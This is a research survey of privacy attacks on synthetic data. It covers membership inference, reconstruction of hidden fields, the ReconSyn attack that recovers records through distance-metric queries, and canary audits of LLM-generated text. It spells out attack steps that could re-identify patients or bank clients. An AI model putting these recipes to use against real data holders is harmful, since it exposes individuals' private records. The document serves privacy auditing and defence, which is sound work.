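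| False positive rate | DOMIAS: true positive rate | Gen-LRA: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The last row is the most worrying. On a list of 10,000 people of whom 100 were in the source data, Gen-LRA would correctly flag about three members and wrongly flag about ten non-members, so nearly a quarter of the people it flagged would be members. But the evidence for that row is thin. Each run used between 250 and 4,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allowed at most four false alarms.

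### Using knowledge of the generator

An attacker who knows how a generator works can tell which parts of its output to examine. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAMA-MIA, an attack on generators that measure selected counts in the source data and build synthetic records to match them. A typical count is the number of people in each combination of age group and income bracket. The three generators attacked in the paper add noise to these counts to satisfy differential privacy.

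The attacker first works out from the generator's code how it chooses which counts to preserve. The attacker then runs the generator about 50 times on samples of reference data, stopping each run once it has made its choices and recording them. If it picks age and income in 48 of the 50 runs, it almost certainly picked them for the real data too. For each likely choice, the attacker divides the share of synthetic records that have the target's values by the share of reference records that do. The target's score is the sum of these ratios, with more weight given to the likelier choices.

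MAMA-MIA is a density comparison restricted to the statistics that the generator is designed to preserve. In tests on 1,000 source records with an epsilon of 10, it reached an AUC of about 0.61 against two of the generators and 0.58 against the third. DOMIAS did not significantly beat guessing. Shadow modelling came close to MAMA-MIA on two generators, but it failed on the third, a slow program called Private-GSD, even with 4,000 shadow datasets. That attempt took almost nine days of processor time, while MAMA-MIA took about six minutes.

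The method also won SNAKE, a 2023 competition in which the targets were households of at least five people. With an epsilon of 10, it scored 0.79 against one generator and 0.71 against another, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The runners-up scored 0.60 and 0.62. Golob and colleagues attribute their higher scores in the competition to the grouping. A household's members were either all in the source data or all absent from it, so the attacker could average the evidence from several records. This is expected, because the privacy guarantee for a group weakens with every additional record.

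Every attack in the following table also requires the synthetic file and some knowledge of the target. The last row previews an attack on unknown fields.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow modelling | The algorithm, and reference data or a synthetic substitute | Ten to several thousand trained generators, taking from minutes to weeks |
| DOMIAS | Reference data | Seconds with a simple density estimate, eight or nine hours with a neural network |
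| Gen-LRA | Reference data | One simple density estimate per target |
| MAMA-MIA | The generator's code and settings, and reference data | About 50 partial runs, taking from seconds to about 20 minutes |
| Linear reconstruction | The known fields of many source records | Solving one optimisation problem |

Shadow modelling takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also proposed substitutes that need less, such as *ReMIA* (2026). Hiding the generator's code would stop MAMA-MIA and make shadow modelling harder, but would not affect the other attacks.

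### Inferring a hidden field for ordinary people

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher adapt the reconstruction theorem to synthetic data. Their attacker knows most fields for the people in the source data and tries to infer one secret yes-or-no field for all of them at once. The attack does not depend on outliers. Ganev and De Cristofaro classify it as requiring part of the training data but no access to the generator.

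Suppose the source data contains only Anna, Ben and Carla, and the secret is whether each has diabetes. The attacker knows that Anna and Carla are women, that Ben and Carla are over 60, and that Anna and Ben rent their homes. After scaling to the size of the source data, the synthetic file suggests about 1.1 women with diabetes, 0.9 people over 60 with diabetes and 0.1 renters with diabetes. The attacker writes a, b and c for the three secrets and looks for values between 0 and 1 that come closest to satisfying

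a + c = 1.1,  b + c = 0.9,  a + b = 0.1.

No values fit exactly. The smallest total error comes from setting c between 0.9 and 1, b at 0 and a at no more than 0.2. Rounded, these values indicate that only Carla has diabetes. Linear programming solves the same problem for thousands of people and counts. It works because every person appears in many overlapping counts, so errors in individual counts tend to cancel out.

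Annamalai and colleagues found that the attack could be highly accurate for arbitrary records, and they designed their test to show that it recovered information about individuals and not just patterns in the population. They tested statistical models, neural networks and differentially private generators. The best generator, which was differentially private, combined protection with reasonable accuracy only in very specific settings. Publishing more synthetic records made the data more useful but the attack far more effective. This is expected in theory, because a larger file contains less sampling noise.

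The attack's main limitation is that the attacker must know the other fields of everyone in the file. An outsider curious about one neighbour would not have that information. An employer, an insurer or another department of the same hospital might well have it, and an ordinary record gives a patient little protection against such an attacker.

### The MIDST competition

Researchers who invent an attack usually choose the generators and datasets they test it on. From December 2024 to February 2025, the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, ran the MIDST competition, in which all entrants attacked the same diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from data step by step and can then turn pure noise into new records. Many earlier privacy tests of diffusion models had used images.

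The source data was a public set of Czech bank records, with about a million transactions by some 5,300 clients. The organisers trained each model on a sample of 20,000 transactions. Entrants attacked generators of either a single table or several linked tables, with either access to the trained models or only their outputs, which made four tracks. The final round of each track used 20 models, with 200 candidate records per model, half of which were in that model's training data. Entrants also received 30 shadow models with the correct answers, so they had more help than a typical outsider would.

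Altogether, 71 participants submitted more than 700 attacks. The organisers ranked them by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing scores 10%. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* reports that a team called Tartan Federer won every track.

| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Single table, with access to the generator | 46% | 39% |
| Linked tables, with access to the generator | 35% | none clearly better than guessing |
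| Single table, outputs only | 25% | 22% |
| Linked tables, outputs only | 23% | 20% |

Tartan Federer began with an attack designed for image generators, which worked less well on tables. With access to a diffusion model, an attacker can add noise to a candidate record and measure how accurately the model removes it. Models tend to be more accurate on records they trained on. The team found that the error depended heavily on the noise they added, so they measured it for many noise samples and at many steps, then trained a classifier on the results. The runner-up in the outputs-only track for single tables combined several existing attacks, including DOMIAS, with measures of the distance between the candidate and the synthetic records.

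These scores show that the outputs alone clearly leak information, but not enough to identify many people reliably. On the list of 10,000 people with 100 members, the winning outputs-only attack would correctly flag 25 members and wrongly flag 990 others, so only 2.5% of the people it flagged would be members. For the winning attack with access to the generator, that share would be 4.4%. A stricter threshold might have picked out a few records with much more confidence, but the competition was not designed to measure that.

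The competition also tested whether individual transactions, rather than people, were in the training sample. Everyone in the data was a client of the bank, and a transaction left out of that sample could belong to a client whose other transactions were included. A successful attack on transactions therefore doesn't directly show that an outsider could find out who banks there.

### Linked tables

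In MIDST, the winning attacks scored lower on linked tables than on a single table, especially with access to the generator. The organisers had expected linked tables to leak at least as much, since an attacker can use the extra tables or ignore them. The competitors may not have found good ways to use the other tables, and the candidate records were transactions in every track.

Later work has focused on the connections between tables. *Finding Connections*, a study of linked synthetic databases, treats a person and all their rows across different tables as a single target, and argues that tests on single rows underestimate the risk to that person. *FERMI* (2026) uses relations between tables to improve membership inference against diffusion models.

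The argument is persuasive because weak evidence from many rows can add up, as it did for the households in SNAKE. It matters for hospitals, whose databases typically keep admissions, prescriptions and test results in separate tables. A patient with 200 ordinary test results may be much easier to recognise than any one of the results.

### Why some health data appears safe

By contrast, the February 2026 study *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* found that generators of clinical time series, trained on moderate numbers of patients, preserved privacy against an attacker who has only the generated data. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference, because each person has less influence on a generator that trains on more people. Stadler and colleagues and Guepin and colleagues used 1,000 source records, and Ward and colleagues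 never used more than 4,000.

The best evidence for this comes from the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*, a follow-up to MIDST that repeated the winning attack while varying one condition at a time. More training data made the attack less successful, both with and without access to the generator. It also improved the quality of the synthetic data, so privacy and usefulness don't always conflict. Producing more synthetic records per real record made the attack more successful, particularly when the training set was small.

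But MIDST's models were trained on 20,000 records and still leaked, so the size of the training set cannot be the whole explanation. In the same experiments, larger models leaked much more than smaller ones without producing clearly better data, and longer training also increased leakage. This helps reconcile the time-series result with the heavy memorisation in Stibbe and colleagues' deliberately overtrained generator. A similar generator trained on more patients, and fewer times on each, has less opportunity to memorise any of them.

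The attacks also differ. Stadler and colleagues aimed their shadow modelling at the people most likely to be exposed, whereas an attack tested on typical patients can fail even if a few patients remain at risk. Attacks that compare distances or densities are also harder to use when each record has many fields, as a long series of measurements does. Ward and colleagues say that better density estimates would probably strengthen their attack on such data. The time-series result is therefore good evidence that simple attacks on a well-trained generator's output fail against most patients, but weaker evidence about a patient with a very unusual course of illness.

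A shortage of good reference data is a less convincing explanation. The Vector Institute gave its attacker records from different bank clients, from a later period, with half the fields replaced by random values, or with all correlations between columns destroyed. These changes had little effect on the success of the outputs-only attack. When the attacker also had access to the generator, the most damaging change lowered its success from 46% to 41%. Guepin and colleagues' attacker lost more accuracy without real data, but mainly because the substitute records already contained traces of the target.

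More computing power may not help much either, depending on the attack. The Vector Institute found that a handful of shadow models was enough, whereas Golob and colleagues found that standard shadow modelling was much less accurate with 50 shadow datasets than with 500. This is probably because the standard attack learns from whole files, so each shadow dataset provides only one example. The MIDST winner's classifier learns from individual records, and a single shadow model provides many.

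*Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026) presents a test of synthetic genomes that used participants in CanPath, Canada's largest population health cohort. Reem Al-Saidi conducted the study with the University of Windsor, according to CanPath's *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (2026). The synthetic genomes came from *HAPNEST*, a program that produces genetic data and associated traits for large numbers of artificial people.

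Unlike the neural networks in the other experiments, HAPNEST assembles each synthetic genome from segments of real ones, with some changes, so pieces of real people's data reach the output by design, however many people are in the source data. A genome also has so many positions that someone who is ordinary at each one is still unique overall, and an attacker can combine small clues from many positions.

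Some generators of ordinary tables work in a similar way, by blending a real record with its closest neighbours. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) attacks these generators with shadow models. An unusual record may differ greatly from even its closest neighbours, so the blend can resemble no other record in the table and be traced back to that person.

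## Tests that measure how close synthetic records are to real ones

Membership inference takes time and expertise, so many suppliers of synthetic data check privacy by measuring how close the synthetic records are to the source records. They call the file safe if those records are no closer than other real data would be. These similarity metrics detect a generator that copies much of its source data, but they can easily miss one that exposes a few people.

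### Three metrics and a pass rule

Before training the generator, the hospital holds some real patients' records out of the training data. It then measures how close the synthetic records and the held-out records are to the training data. The distance between two records is usually the number of columns in which they differ for categories, and the ordinary geometric distance for numbers.

| Metric | What it measures | The synthetic file passes if |
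|---|---|---|
| Identical match share | The share of records that exactly match a source record | The share is no higher than for the held-out set |
| Distance to closest record | The distance from each record to the nearest source record | The 5th percentile is no lower than for the held-out set |
| Nearest neighbour distance ratio | That distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest source record | The 5th percentile is no lower than for the held-out set |

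A ratio near zero means that a synthetic record is much closer to one real person's record than to any other, as a copy of an unusual patient's record would be. Suppliers typically call a file private if it passes every test they use.

A synthetic record can match a real patient by coincidence, which is why the test includes a held-out set. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that the absence of matches doesn't prove privacy either. Some researchers report only the distance between synthetic and real records, without the held-out comparison. According to *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), this causes false alarms wherever real records naturally cluster together.

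Ganev and De Cristofaro wrote in 2026 that half of the leading suppliers of synthetic data rely entirely on distance metrics to demonstrate privacy to their clients. They add that the European Commission used these metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients, and that several recent papers on diffusion and language-model generators offer no other evidence of privacy. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, name some of the best-known of these generators, including the diffusion models TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. The developers of Avatar, a generator that blends neighbouring records, also used distance metrics, according to *Neighborhood Watch*.

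### How a harmful file can pass

Suppose the hospital releases 1,000 synthetic patients. Ten are exact copies of real patients with rare diseases, and the other 990 are far from any real patient. To find the 5th percentile, the hospital sorts the 1,000 distances from smallest to largest and takes the 50th. The ten copies come first, with distances of zero, but the 50th distance belongs to one of the other 990 records, so the file passes the test. It would still pass if it contained 49 copies.

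The ratio test misses the copies for the same reason. The identical match share would reveal them if the held-out set contained few matches, but not if the generator had changed each patient's bill by a dollar. Anyone who knew the ten patients could still recognise them in the altered records and learn their diagnoses.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, built a more extreme example. Their file contained every outlier in the source data, each moved imperceptibly, plus five copies of a single common point for every source record. It passed all three tests. A copy of the held-out set also passes, because its distances are the same as the held-out set's, even though releasing it would publish real people's records.

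### Files that pass and still leak

No sensible generator would produce those files, so it matters more how the metrics perform on ordinary ones. Yao and colleagues trained three older generators on three public datasets and made more than 10,000 synthetic files. In seven of the nine combinations, every file passed all three tests. The highest failure rate was 12%, for a Bayesian network trained on British census data.

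They then ran a shadow-model attack against 100 unusual records in each combination. In most combinations, the AUC was at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these records, and for some it was above 0.8. For the Bayesian network on the British census, the attack worked equally well whether or not they included the files that had failed. Average distance also showed no correlation with the attack's success in the combination where they compared the two. Moving the cut-off anywhere between the minimum and the 10th percentile didn't help either, since every file still passed.

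The problem extended beyond outliers. In one combination, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 source records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

Diffusion models gave similar results. Ten files from TabDDPM and ten from ClavaDDPM all passed the distance test. The attack that won the MIDST competition, using only the outputs, identified more than 5% of the members for most of these files with no false positives. But each test had only 200 non-members, so the actual false positive rate could have been around 1%.

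A synthetic file can reveal that someone's record was in the source data without containing a close copy of it. In an American census dataset, only one record had "Holland-Netherlands" as the native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files CTGAN generated when the source data included that record, and in none when it didn't. An attacker could therefore work out that the person was in the source data just by searching for the country. But the synthetic records with that value differed from the real one in other columns and were not the closest to it. A distance calculated over 15 columns gives the country no more weight than any other.

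Haney, Pujol and Ted report the same problem with open-source tools in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, a post on Ted's privacy blog. They found a successful attack for every combination of dataset and generator they tried, although the tools very often rated the generator as safe at their default settings.

### Reconstructing records from the scores

The metrics can also leak information. Many suppliers let clients generate new files and see the scores for each one, as evidence that the data is safe. Every score is calculated from the source data, so a client can use the scores to learn about that data.

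Ganev and De Cristofaro's simplest attack takes two queries. The attacker submits a synthetic file, notes how many records exactly match the source data, then adds the target's record and submits the file again. If the count rises, the target was in the source data. To infer an unknown field, the attacker tries each possible value to see which produces a match. Both attacks were right every time. The first took less than a second, while shadow-model attacks on the same data took up to 124 hours and were usually much less accurate.

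Their second attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without knowing any of them beforehand:

1. The attacker generates a large synthetic sample and looks for small, isolated clusters, where outliers are likely to be.
2. The attacker submits a candidate record from one of these clusters along with many copies of a common record whose distance is already known. The overall score then reveals the candidate's own distance to the nearest source record.
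3. If the distance is zero, the candidate is a source record.
4. If the distance is small, the attacker changes one column at a time. Suppose the candidate differs from a real patient in two columns. If changing the postcode raises the distance to three, the postcode was already right. If changing the diagnosis leaves the distance at two or lowers it to one, the diagnosis was wrong.
5. The attacker tries other values in the wrong columns until the distance reaches zero.

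ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in every dataset, from all five generators. On two of the three most complex datasets, it recovered most of these by correcting near misses. The attacker needed up to 5,000 synthetic files and many more queries to the metrics. With one file and one set of scores, the attack recovered at most 17% of the outliers in a small census table, with many false matches, and none in the other datasets. Someone who downloads a published file can therefore recover far fewer outliers this way than a client with an account.

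Training the generator with differential privacy does not stop the attack, because the generator's guarantee does not cover the scores, which are computed from the source data. Even with an epsilon of 0.1, ReconSyn recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the same small census table. It recovered all of them when the generator picked values at random. That table had only about 100,000 possible records, which made lucky guesses common, but an attacker could use the scores to confirm a correct guess in a table of any size.

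The supplier could add noise to the scores, but each new score would then use up some of the privacy budget, so the supplier couldn't offer unlimited files. It could limit the number of queries, but many suppliers install their software on the client's machines, where they can't enforce a limit. It could hide the scores, but clients would then have to trust its claim that a file had passed. A hospital avoids this attack if it runs the tests internally and never shows the results to outsiders.

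### Why deleting close records can expose people

Some suppliers delete any synthetic record that is too close to a real one. This removes obvious copies, but it can leave gaps that show where the real records are.

Suppose a very large synthetic file includes patients with a rare disease at every age from 80 to 95, except 87. An attacker who knows that the supplier uses a filter can infer that a real patient with the disease is most likely 87. The gap around an outlier like this is easier to interpret than the gaps around typical patients, because an outlier has few real neighbours whose gaps could overlap with its own.

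Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this with points on a plane. They drew 100,000 synthetic datasets from the true distribution instead of training a generator on the source data, so any leak could come only from the filter. After filtering, every outlier in the source data showed up as a hole, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese".

The demonstration does not extend easily to tables with many columns, because most combinations of values never occur in them, so a missing one reveals little. An attacker who is already targeting a particular person can still check whether records like that person's are suspiciously absent.

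### What the metrics are good for

Speed is the strongest argument for similarity metrics. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a data holder with billions of records that releases a new synthetic file every week. Training hundreds of shadow models before each release would take so long that the data would be out of date. A distance test requires no further model training, and its user does not need to know how to design an attack.

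The metrics also detect leaked records, as intended. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed source records into files of other real records. As the leaked share of the source data rose from none to all, the identical match share and a normalised distance score both rose from about 0 to 1 on all three datasets. Simple metrics like these can catch a severe leak that a more sophisticated test misses. DOMIAS, an actual attack, scored only 0.03 on the Texas hospital data even when the file contained every source record.

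Distances also catch near copies. When Plasencia Palacios and colleagues heavily overtrained a generator on the hospital data, fewer than 2% of the records it produced were exact matches, but the distance score rose from about zero to 0.48. These leaks were large, though, and the smallest deliberate leak in the mixing experiment was 20% of the source data. The results therefore don't contradict those of Yao and colleagues, who looked for exposed individuals in files that contained mostly new records.

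Researchers on both sides have had commercial ties. Several researchers who wrote the study that supports the metrics work for Aindo, a supplier. When Ganev and De Cristofaro surveyed the market, Aindo relied on the distance ratio and did not offer differential privacy. Ganev worked for a competitor that offered differential privacy.

Some recent papers rely less on the metrics. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) calls its distance test "privacy screening" and adds two membership attacks. *CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a differentially private generator, reports distances alongside four attacks. It also runs the attacks on real training records presented as synthetic, to confirm that the attacks can detect a leak.

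### ReMIA: comparing two generators

Two methods proposed in 2026 are intended to measure leakage better without the heavy computation of shadow modelling. *ReMIA*, also from Aindo, requires the data holder to train the generator only twice.

The hospital splits its patients at random into two equal groups, trains a generator on each group and samples a synthetic file from each generator. It then trains a classifier to identify which file a synthetic record came from, until the classifier is almost perfect on those records, and runs it on the real patients' records. Both groups come from the same population, so if the classifier can identify which group a patient was in, the synthetic files must carry traces of individual patients. The hospital can also put some patients in both groups so that each generator trains on more of the data.

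The developers tested *ReMIA* on 33 combinations of dataset and generator, and ran the slower shadow-model attacks on 21. They counted a risk as found if the AUC was above 0.5 in every repetition.

| Test | Times the generator trains | Extra real data, relative to the training set | Risk found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest record | 1 | Same size | 3 of 33 |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 times | 22 of 33 |
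| *ReMIA* | 2 | Half to the same size | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, most unusual record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times | 19 of 21 |

*ReMIA* clearly improves on the distance test, but it is a weak indicator of risk for the most exposed patients. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of the shadow-model attack on a typical record, but only 0.17 when the attack targeted the most unusual record. Its result is also an average, which can hide the exposure of a few people.

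The test also examines generators trained on half to two-thirds of the available records. If the hospital then trains the final generator on all of them, *ReMIA* may overstate the average leakage, because generators tend to leak less when they train on more people.

### Counting matches that would have happened anyway

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs no extra training and uses only the source data, the synthetic data and a held-out set. The audit was developed mainly at Google and tested on text, but it also applies to tables.

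The data holder assigns each person to the source data or the held-out set by a coin flip, then generates synthetic data from the source data. The auditor lists features that belong to only one person, such as a phone number or an unusual phrase, and counts how many of them appear in the synthetic data. A match with someone in the held-out set cannot come from training on that person's record. Amin and colleagues call such a match a phantom disclosure. It can happen by coincidence, or because a language model was already trained on the same information from another source.

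One test used a language model fine-tuned on financial documents containing fictitious personal details. The synthetic text contained 492 such details from the source data and 271 from the held-out set. About 271 of the 492 would therefore have appeared without training on them, so training accounts for only about 221. Counting all 492 as leakage would more than double the estimate.

The same counts give a lower bound on epsilon. If a procedure satisfies differential privacy with epsilon ε and delta zero, each match comes from the source data with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The observed share was 64%. After allowing for chance, Amin and colleagues put the probability at no less than 59%, so epsilon is at least 0.36. That is a very low bound for a model trained without differential privacy. When they counted people instead of details and looked for long copied phrases, the bound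 for the same model rose to 3.24, so the result depends heavily on what the auditor looks for.

With differentially private training at an epsilon of 10, the synthetic text contained only 26 personal details, 15 from the source data and 11 from the held-out set. Chance could easily explain that difference. Asking a language model to rewrite a collection of postings without personal information left 121 personal details, 116 of them from the source data.

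The audit also shows the data holder which details leaked. If the auditor of a table checked for values that only one person has, the audit would list the "Holland-Netherlands" record that the distance tests missed. But the audit can find only the kinds of features that the auditor specifies.

An audit that relies on a held-out set can also use only the records of people who happen to be in the data. Haney and colleagues found this a severe limitation, because their attacks were much more successful when they could design canaries (records planted in the training data) to exploit a particular generator. A hospital that can plant canaries before training can therefore test its generator much more rigorously than one that only examines the finished file.

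## Experiments on text written by language models

A company that holds private text, such as emails or chat logs, can release synthetic text instead. It usually fine-tunes an existing language model on its private documents, prompts the model to write new ones, and releases only those.

Synthetic text has no columns whose averages and correlations an attacker could compare, so attacks on tables don't carry over directly. Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, planted canaries in the private text and detected them in the synthetic text, although an attacker with access to the generator did much better.

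### Two attacks on synthetic reviews and news

Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three public datasets, which contained 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, 120,000 news articles and 100,000 short texts from SNLI, a collection for testing logical inference. Every text had a label, and each prompt specified the label for the text to be generated, as in "a sentence with a positive sentiment". The generator wrote as many texts as the source data contained, with the same mix of labels. Meeus and colleagues' slides include one synthetic film review that reads "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year".

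The synthetic reviews were also useful. A classifier trained on them correctly judged the sentiment of 91.5% of real reviews, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

Each test used 1,000 canaries. In some tests, the canaries were real texts that the researchers had held out of the source data, and in others they were texts written by a language model. The researchers inserted about half of the canaries into the source data, initially 12 times each, and left out the rest.

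The first attack scores each synthetic text by its similarity to the canary, then averages the 25 highest scores. One version measures similarity by how many words the two texts share. Another compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

The second attack uses bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. The attacker counts every pair in the synthetic file and estimates the probability that word b follows word a:

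P(b | a) = (count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V)

V is the number of different words in the file. Adding 1 to the count gives pairs missing from the file a probability above zero. The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in the canary to get a probability for the whole text.

Ordinary phrases get a high probability whether or not the canary was in the source data. To correct for this, the attacker trains four shadow models, two with the canary and two without, and has each one write a synthetic file. The final score is the canary's probability in the released file divided by its average probability in the four shadow files.

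Suppose the canary is "haunting cello score". Each file contains 1,000 different words, and "haunting" occurs 50 times and "cello" 10 times. In the released file, "haunting cello" occurs 4 times and "cello score" 5 times. The canary's probability is then 5/1,050 × 6/1,010, or about 28 in a million. The two shadow files made with the canary have the same counts. In the two made without it, "haunting cello" occurs once and "cello score" twice, which gives about 6 in a million. The average for the four shadow files is about 17 in a million, so the released file scores 28/17, or about 1.7. If it had the same counts as the files made without the canary, it would score about 0.3.

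The bigram attack worked best on all three datasets. The following table gives the AUC for canaries taken from real text.

| Source data | Bigrams | Shared words | Embeddings | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the bigram attack identified 10% of the film-review canaries and 5% of the news canaries. It improved when the generator wrote more text, while the similarity attacks barely improved.

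Bigrams probably work better because the generator rarely copied long phrases. In one test on film reviews, the canaries were 50 words long and appeared 16 times each in the source data. Files from generators trained on a canary contained an average of 29.6 of its word pairs, compared with 28.0 for files from other generators. For sequences of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The evidence therefore consists of many small changes in how often words occur together. An audit that counts copied personal details or long phrases, like the one by Amin and colleagues, could easily miss these changes.

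These scores are for an attacker who trained the shadow models on the private dataset itself, with canaries added, which normally only the data holder could do.

### Why very unusual canaries can fail

Audits of language models often use canaries made of improbable text, such as random words, because models memorise it distinctively. Meeus and colleagues found that an audit of synthetic text that uses such canaries can greatly understate the privacy risk.

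The researchers used perplexity to measure how improbable a sequence was. A perplexity of 31 means that, on average, a language model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely options. Random sequences had a perplexity of about 100,000. The attack improved steadily as perplexity rose when the attacker had access to the generator, but with only the synthetic text to work from, the attacker did slightly better at first, then worse, until the attack was no better than guessing.

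This is because a prompt for a positive film review leads the generator to write something like a film review. Even if it has memorised a string of random words, it has almost no chance of starting it. The method of choosing words makes this even less likely, because at each step the generator picked only from the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability.

Their remedy is a canary with a typical beginning and an improbable ending. If the generator happens to begin a review the same way, what it has memorised influences how it continues. The researchers took the first 10, 20 or 30 words from a real text and had a language model complete the canary with less likely words, keeping the overall perplexity close to 31.

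| Words taken from a real text | Film reviews: AUC | Film reviews: true positives at 1% false positives | News: AUC | News: true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 8.1% | 0.69 | 8.9% |
| First 10 | 0.72 | 5.7% | 0.65 | 5.3% |
| First 20 | 0.73 | 6.9% | 0.72 | 6.9% |
| First 30 | 0.76 | 6.9% | 0.71 | 5.5% |
| All | 0.74 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 3.9% |

Mixed canaries had the best AUC on both datasets, but the gain on news was small. At a false positive rate of 1%, they did worse on both datasets than canaries with no real words. The results at 1% are uncertain, since 1% of about 500 non-members is only about five false alarms. The experiment gives good reason to avoid extremely improbable canaries, but it doesn't show that the mixed design is best for finding the most exposed texts.

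### Training a second model on the synthetic text

Mitchell and colleagues, at Google, developed a more powerful attack. They started with about 466,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public during a federal investigation. They added 3,000 canaries to these emails, held out another 3,000 as a control, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the result. In the main experiments, each inserted canary appeared ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails.

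The researchers had Gemma write most of the canaries. They prompted it for a realistic internal email from a large American energy company around the year 2000, and varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 0.8, one canary was an ordinary message about a late propane delivery. At 3, the canaries were mostly fragments in a mixture of languages and scripts.

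Canaries written this way contain nobody's private information, so an auditor can read and repeat them without exposing anyone. Meeus and colleagues' mixed canaries lack this advantage because they begin with words from real records.

The attack has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on the 100,000 synthetic emails. This copy is the attack model.
2. For each canary, calculate how much more probable it is according to the attack model than according to the original Gemma.
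3. Compare the scores of the inserted canaries with those of the control set.

Comparing against the original Gemma corrects for text to which any language model would assign a high probability, as the shadow models do in the bigram attack. Ponomareva and colleagues note that simple attacks based on how well a model predicts a text often fail on large language models.

The attack can detect traces that are too faint to see in any one email. Suppose training on a canary raises the chance that a certain phrase appears in a synthetic email from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. In 100,000 emails, the phrase would appear about 15 times instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But if the canary affects 40 such phrases independently, their total count rises from about 400 to 600, far more than chance would explain.

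The bigram attack also combines small clues, but only from adjacent words. A language model can learn that certain people, places and topics tend to occur together, even when the wording differs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a possible link to experiments in which models pass on traits through apparently unrelated text.

An outsider could run this attack with only the synthetic text, a copy of the original public model and the text being tested for membership. The attack requires no shadow models or similar private data. Training the attack model took 128 chip-hours, the same as fine-tuning the generator and much less than the 800 needed to generate the synthetic emails.

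The published pseudocode lists the inserted canaries as an input when training the attack model. Training on them would invalidate the test. This is probably a mistake, because in the written description the attack model trains on the 100,000 synthetic emails.

### Measuring leakage with mu

Mitchell and colleagues report leakage as a number called mu (μ), which comes from a variant of differential privacy. Imagine that the attacker sees one number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 if the target was not in the source data, and on μ if it was. When μ is 0, the curves are identical and the attacker can only guess. The larger μ is, the less the curves overlap.

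An auditor can calculate μ from an attack's true and false positive rates:

μ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, the z values are 0.67 and −0.67, so μ is 1.35. The researchers treat any μ above this as a worrying amount of leakage. With 3,000 canaries in each set, the highest μ their test can report is 7.17, which it reaches when the attack separates the two sets perfectly.

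The reported μ is the largest value found across many thresholds, so it describes the attack at its best. For canaries written at a temperature of 2, the reported μ is 2.50, but the true positive rates at 1% and 10% false positives correspond to μ values of only about 1.9 and 1.7. It is therefore best to read μ alongside these rates.

### Results on the Enron emails

In the following table, every canary appeared ten times, and the attacker had only the synthetic emails.

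| Canary | μ, bigram attack | μ, attack model | True positives at 1% false positives, attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17% |
| Written at temperature 1 | 0.23 | 2.23 | 18% |
| Written at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Written at temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Real beginning, improbable ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17% |
| Real Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
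| Random tokens (words or parts of words) | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2% |

The bigram attack barely beat guessing, but this comparison understates its strength. Mitchell and colleagues ran it on a single synthetic file without shadow models, so unlike their own attack, it had no correction for how ordinary each canary was. They note that adding shadow models should strengthen both attacks. Even so, an outsider with one file and no similar private data can do far more with the attack model than with the bigram attack.

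Leakage fell sharply when each canary appeared three times instead of ten. The attack model's μ dropped to between 0.26 and 0.70, and no true positive rate at 1% false positives exceeded 3%. Canaries written at temperatures of 2 and above leaked most at ten repetitions, but those written at 0.8 leaked most at three. An auditor who planted only strange, high-temperature canaries, a few times each, would have underestimated the leakage of ordinary emails.

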